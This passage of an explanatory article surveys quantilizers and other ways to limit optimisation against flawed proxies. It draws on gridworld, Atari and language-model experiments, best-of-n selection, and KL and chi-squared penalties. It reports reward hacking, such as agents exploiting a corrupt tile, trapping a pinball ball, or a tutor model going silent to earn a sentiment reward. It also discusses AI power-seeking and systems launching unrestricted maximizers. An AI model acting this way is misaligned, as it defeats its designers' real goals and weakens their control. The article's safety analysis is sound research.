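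MIRI similarly argues that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so is very unusual in its base distribution. But people often seek power in ordinary ways. If 5% of managers' plans ask for a bigger budget and more authority, and these plans score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose one of them half the time. Most managers eventually stop seeking more, but a system that makes this choice repeatedly could end up with much more power than any of them.

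The theorem counts possible goals and doesn't show which goals a real system would have. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove anyone will build a dangerous power-seeking AI.

### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

A satisficer can reach its threshold by launching a maximizer. A quantilizer has some protection against this, because the 1/q bound applies to all of an action's consequences, including what other machines do. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a runaway maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that chance to at most 1 in 10,000, whether it writes the program itself or pays someone else to do it.

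*Mild optimization* adds that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, "isn't just as happy" to turn itself into a maximizer, because a quantilizer must spread its choice over a range of good outcomes and a maximizer would concentrate on one very good outcome.

The protection is weaker where people often use optimisers. If 1 in 200 of the plans software engineers made for scheduling trains involved running a powerful, unrestricted optimiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose such a plan half the time. Most optimisers that engineers use today, such as programs that look for the shortest delivery route, are harmless, so designers can't simply remove them all from the base distribution. Defining which ones to remove is also hard. *Mild optimization* points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a particular state, and that in many steps of reasoning, taking the best option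 is just as easy as taking a random good one.

A quantilizer could also build another quantilizer, which would bring back the problem of repeated decisions. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, each generation of systems helps choose the next one's base distribution and scoring rule. With q = 0.1, three generations could multiply the original risk by 1,000. The comment that proposed sampling small changes also suggests requiring each new system to have a much lower risk than the last, perhaps half. If the first generation's risk were at most 1 in 10,000, and each later generation's risk were at most half the previous one's, the total risk would stay below 1 in 5,000 for any number of generations. But the earlier systems would have to estimate these risks, and one that badly underestimated them could approve a dangerous successor.

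## Does limiting optimisation work in experiments and in language models?

Researchers seem to have tested quantilizers only in small simulated tasks, where quantilizers clearly beat maximizers but seldom beat plain imitation. Language models provide much more evidence, because their developers already use a selection method that satisfies nearly the same bound as quantilizers.

### A grid with one corrupt tile

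The first test appeared in 2017, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. An agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles and earns a reward at every step. The grid has one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, one corrupt tile, and empty tiles worth 0.1 each. The corrupt tile shows the agent a reward of 1 but is really worth 0.

The quantilising agent visits every tile, picks one at random from those whose displayed reward reaches a threshold, then goes there and stays. This is simpler than Taylor's design, since the threshold is a level of reward rather than a fraction q, and the agent has no model of human behaviour. The table shows true reward per step, averaged over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning, a standard learning method, nearly always makes the move that looks best. Softmax chooses more randomly but favours moves that look good.

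| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. With one goal tile, its average observed reward was 0.923, but its true reward was only 0.009. The quantilising agent's observed reward was about the same, and its true reward was usually far higher.

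With four goal tiles, an agent that picks one of the five high-scoring tiles at random should reach a goal tile in four runs out of five and earn nothing in the other. Its average reward should be 0.72, which is close to the results. With one goal tile, the same calculation gives 0.45, and all three thresholds should give the same result because no tile displays a reward between 0.1 and 0.9. The results were lower and varied a lot, and the paper doesn't explain why.

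The experiment mostly illustrates that quantilizing helps when good options outnumber corrupt ones. The paper suggests that good options may also outnumber corrupt ones in a boat-racing game where a trained agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizing agent could give up the extra points and choose among many ways to win.

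### Imitating the best demonstrations

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks, using demonstrations by human players. In each task, a system trained only on the proxy scored well without doing what the designer wanted.

| Task | Proxy | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
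| Hopper | Average forward lean | Move forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate that fraction. He tried values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Every quantilizer beat the maximizer on the designer's real objective.

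The comparison with imitating all the demonstrations was less favourable, and only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper was clearly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks is stronger than these results support.

Video Pinball should have been the best case, because it was the only task where the proxy could miss harm but not benefits, as the theoretical guarantee requires. A shortage of data may partly explain why it wasn't. Carey had 380 pinball games, so the top 1% contained about four, compared with about 38 in Hopper. A network trained on four games may do things that no player did, and the 1/q bound doesn't cover those actions.

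### Best-of-n is nearly a quantilizer

Developers don't face this shortage with a language model, because they can draw as many answers from it as their computing budget allows. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers to the same request, score each with a proxy and return the highest-scoring one. The proxy is often a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings.

Suppose the base model gives a certain answer with probability p. Best-of-n can return that answer only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × p. No answer therefore becomes more than n times as likely as before, so the expected harm of best-of-n is at most n times the base model's. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limits.

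A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all its answers from the top 1% of the base model's answers, while best-of-100 takes about 63% of them from there. On average, the quantilizer's answer scores higher than 99.5% of the base model's answers, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. The quantilizer scores slightly higher for the same limit on risk, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

Developers of leading models use best-of-n widely, including in training, according to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). But they draw answers from the language model itself, which may be much less trustworthy than the people a quantilizer should imitate. The limit also covers only one round of selection. If developers train a new model on the winning answers and repeat the process, the factors of n can multiply.

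### When more selection starts to hurt

Developers can't use a limit on harm to work out when extra selection stops improving the average answer. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. Just as the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value, the highest-scoring answer is often one that the proxy overrates. This can get worse as developers draw more answers.

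Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows, the average true value of best-of-n either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it changes direction, it either rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking, or falls and then rises.

To illustrate the peak with an invented example, suppose true value rises steadily with the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer to 0.95 at the 95th percentile, then falls steadily back to 0 for the highest-scoring answer.

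| n, or 1/q | Best-of-n | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The quantilizer reaches a higher peak because it discards the worst answers completely, but it falls faster because it concentrates on the top-scoring answers, where the score is misleading. Both methods can satisfy the 1/q bound and still perform badly if q is too small or n is too large.

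Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test with 60,000 answers from a small language model, and made the proxy misleading only at the top. They compared best-of-n with a softer method that draws n answers and then chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher scores. Even when just the top 5% was misleading, a tuned version of the softer method beat best-of-n by about 10% from around n = 50.

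They also used a more realistic set-up, in which an established reward model stood in for people's preferences. They trained much smaller proxies to predict its judgements, sometimes after reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each proxy ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n grew, while in others the proxy was so poor that any selection made the answers worse.

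The HedgeTune algorithm can find the best n or degree of softness, but it needs a sample of answers with true scores. Developers could get those scores from careful human review or a more expensive reward model. As with Gillen's method, the sample will probably miss very rare disasters.

Huang and colleagues explain why the errors grow. Let ε be the proxy's typical error on the base model's answers, measured as the square root of the average squared error. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it multiplies the average squared error by at most n and the typical error by at most √n. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, they show that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

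C/n + √n × ε

C measures how hard it is to find that policy's answers among the base model's. If rewards run from 0 to 1, C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the total is about 0.2 at n = 100 and 0.33 at n = 1,000. At n = 10,000 it is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss itself grows with √n, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large risk

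When developers train a language model to earn high scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, usually measured in units called nats. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q, it is the sum over all outputs x of

P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

This is an average, so a huge change to a rare output may hardly affect it. Suppose the base model produces a catastrophic output with probability 10⁻⁹, and training raises this to 1% while leaving the proportions of all other outputs unchanged. The KL divergence is

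0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. This is roughly 30 times the model's divergence, yet the quantilizer can't raise the probability of the catastrophic output above 10⁻⁷. The model can therefore be 100,000 times as likely to cause the catastrophe, despite its smaller divergence. If the model also had a divergence of 4.6 nats, all from making that one output more likely, it could produce it about a quarter of the time.

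KL divergence is still useful because an output that is impossible under the base distribution stays impossible at any finite KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that a common alternative, total variation distance, lacks this protection. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. When a system maximises its score within a limit on this distance, only the actions that maximise the score become more likely, even if a perfectly trustworthy person would never take them.

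### Errors with heavy tails

How much a system can gain from a small change depends on how common extreme scores are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish heavy-tailed scores from light-tailed ones in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given score falls more slowly than any exponential as that score rises, so extremely high scores are less rare than in a light-tailed distribution.

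They prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy produces outputs that score above t about 1/t of the time. This adds roughly the same amount to the average whatever t is, but the KL divergence shrinks as t grows. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

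| Score t | How often the new policy exceeds it | Cost with a heavy tail | Cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy hardly improves anything that people care about. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, by which they mean only that the outcome is no better than the base model's. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit.

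They find much the same for a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random from all outputs scoring above a high threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then take on more risk for almost no gain.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of outputs, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then used an automated search to find inputs with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 but require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base model, which was very unlikely to write it. These reward models therefore showed no sign of the exploit in the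 theorem, which achieves high scores with little divergence from the base model.

This doesn't mean they were safe to optimise. In the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true quality fell under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the answer worse. Other proxies could have heavy tails. Financial returns do, so a stock-trading system rewarded by profit might have this problem. Its designers could cap the reward, but the reward would then penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

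### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested a KL limit on a language model. One copy of Mixtral, an open model, played a student in a conversation, and the system they were training played the teacher. A small program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this rating as its reward. The base distribution was Mixtral's prediction of what a teacher would write. The teacher's KL divergence from this base distribution could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

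With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then usually gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because after a few empty replies Mixtral also predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it gave empty replies less reliably.

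Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also made the conversations longer without increasing the budget. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence, because behaviour can change permanently even when the average per word is low.

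A distance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". Mixtral apparently assigned such silence a higher probability than its frequency among real teachers, and training exploited the difference. The result fits their argument that imitators tend not to rule out simple behaviour, but it doesn't test their claim that the most dangerous strategies are simple.

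A quantilizer would be vulnerable to the same flaw in its base distribution, but a moderate q would limit the damage. If Mixtral produced a silent teacher once in 22,000 conversations, a quantilizer that chose whole conversations with q = 0.01 would produce one at most once in 220. With q = 1/22,000, it might produce one every time.

### Penalties that notice rare outputs

Chi-squared divergence is more sensitive than KL divergence to large increases in the probability of rare outputs. To calculate it, one takes the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, which gives large ratios more weight, and averages over the base distribution.

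| Change from the base model | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest increase for any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one output from 10⁻⁹ to 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 times |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 100 times |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 49 | 100 times |

The dangerous change in the first row is the smallest by KL divergence but by far the largest by chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared limit of 99 would still let a system raise the output's probability from 10⁻⁹ to about 0.03%. That is much lower than the 25% that a KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow, but about 3,000 times the quantilizer's limit.

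Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n that uses a chi-squared penalty. It draws a pool of answers, calculates a cut-off from their scores, and returns an answer at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. The method is close to a quantilizer in which an answer's probability increases gradually with its score.

Suppose nearly all answers score 0, one very rare answer scores 1, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. With a KL penalty, the best policy would make the rare answer about 22,000 times as likely, because the increase grows exponentially with the score. With a chi-squared penalty, the best policy would make it only 11 times as likely.

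Huang and colleagues prove that their method does as well as any method can, up to a constant, if developers choose β correctly. Developers have to make that choice without knowing exactly how wrong the proxy is. Drawing more answers can't push the method's performance below a guaranteed level. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with the new method levelled off.

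Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply a chi-squared penalty to systems that make many decisions. Much like Kosoy's method, the penalty compares how often the new and base policies reach each situation and take each action there. This can catch a policy that changes each action only slightly but ends up in very different situations.

The experiments covered four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and the training of a language model on human feedback. In traffic control, for example, the proxy was the average speed of vehicles and the real aim was to shorten journeys. Optimising the proxy alone gave worse true results than the base policy in every setting. Penalties based on the situations a policy reaches gave better true results in all four than the usual penalties, which are based only on its actions. Chi-squared penalties often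 did better than KL penalties and tended to be less sensitive to the exact strength chosen.

The method relies on the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. With gains measured in standard deviations, it is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

The same inequality applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice. If the base distribution's scores follow a bell curve, it guarantees these true gains:

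| q | Proxy gain | True gain if r = 0.9 | True gain if r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | At least 0.40 | At least 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | At least 0.50 | At least 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | No guaranteed gain | At least 1.27 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't justify choosing from the top 1%. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength of the penalty as the spread of proxy scores times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The penalty is about a third as strong at r = 0.99 as at r = 0.9, so designers who overestimate r will optimise too hard.

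### Has anyone tried a quantilizer on a frontier model?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a true quantilizer on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). In 2024, Cohen and colleagues cited only three works on quantilizing, which were Taylor's original paper, the gridworld study and Carey's. Laidlaw and colleagues mentioned quantilizers as an alternative but didn't include one in their comparison. Most of the language models in the best-of-n and penalty experiments were small or are now several years old.

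Work from 2026 has focused on how different kinds of optimisation exploit a flawed score. Wang and colleagues treat selection and training as two ways of amplifying the same errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds a third, repeatedly rewriting a model's instructions. In one commercial system, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had merely adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

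Best-of-n has a fixed limit for any given n, but limiting a prompt's length gives no comparable protection, because one short instruction can completely change what a model does. Wahi also warns against judging danger by distance alone. A proxy that rates every answer five points too high still ranks them perfectly, so any amount of selection is harmless.

A basic test of a quantilizer would be easy to run. Researchers could ask a current coding model for 1,000 solutions to each of many problems and rank them by visible tests. They could then compare a random choice from the top ten with the top-ranked solution, using hidden tests to detect cheating. The results would probably resemble existing ones for best-of-n, since the two methods are so similar.

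A more informative test would need a base distribution that people have good reason to trust, and tasks in which a system makes many connected decisions. Even such a test could not directly check the protection against very rare catastrophes. Khalaf and colleagues ranked about ten million answers for each proxy, and an output with a probability of one in a billion would have had about a 1% chance of appearing among them.
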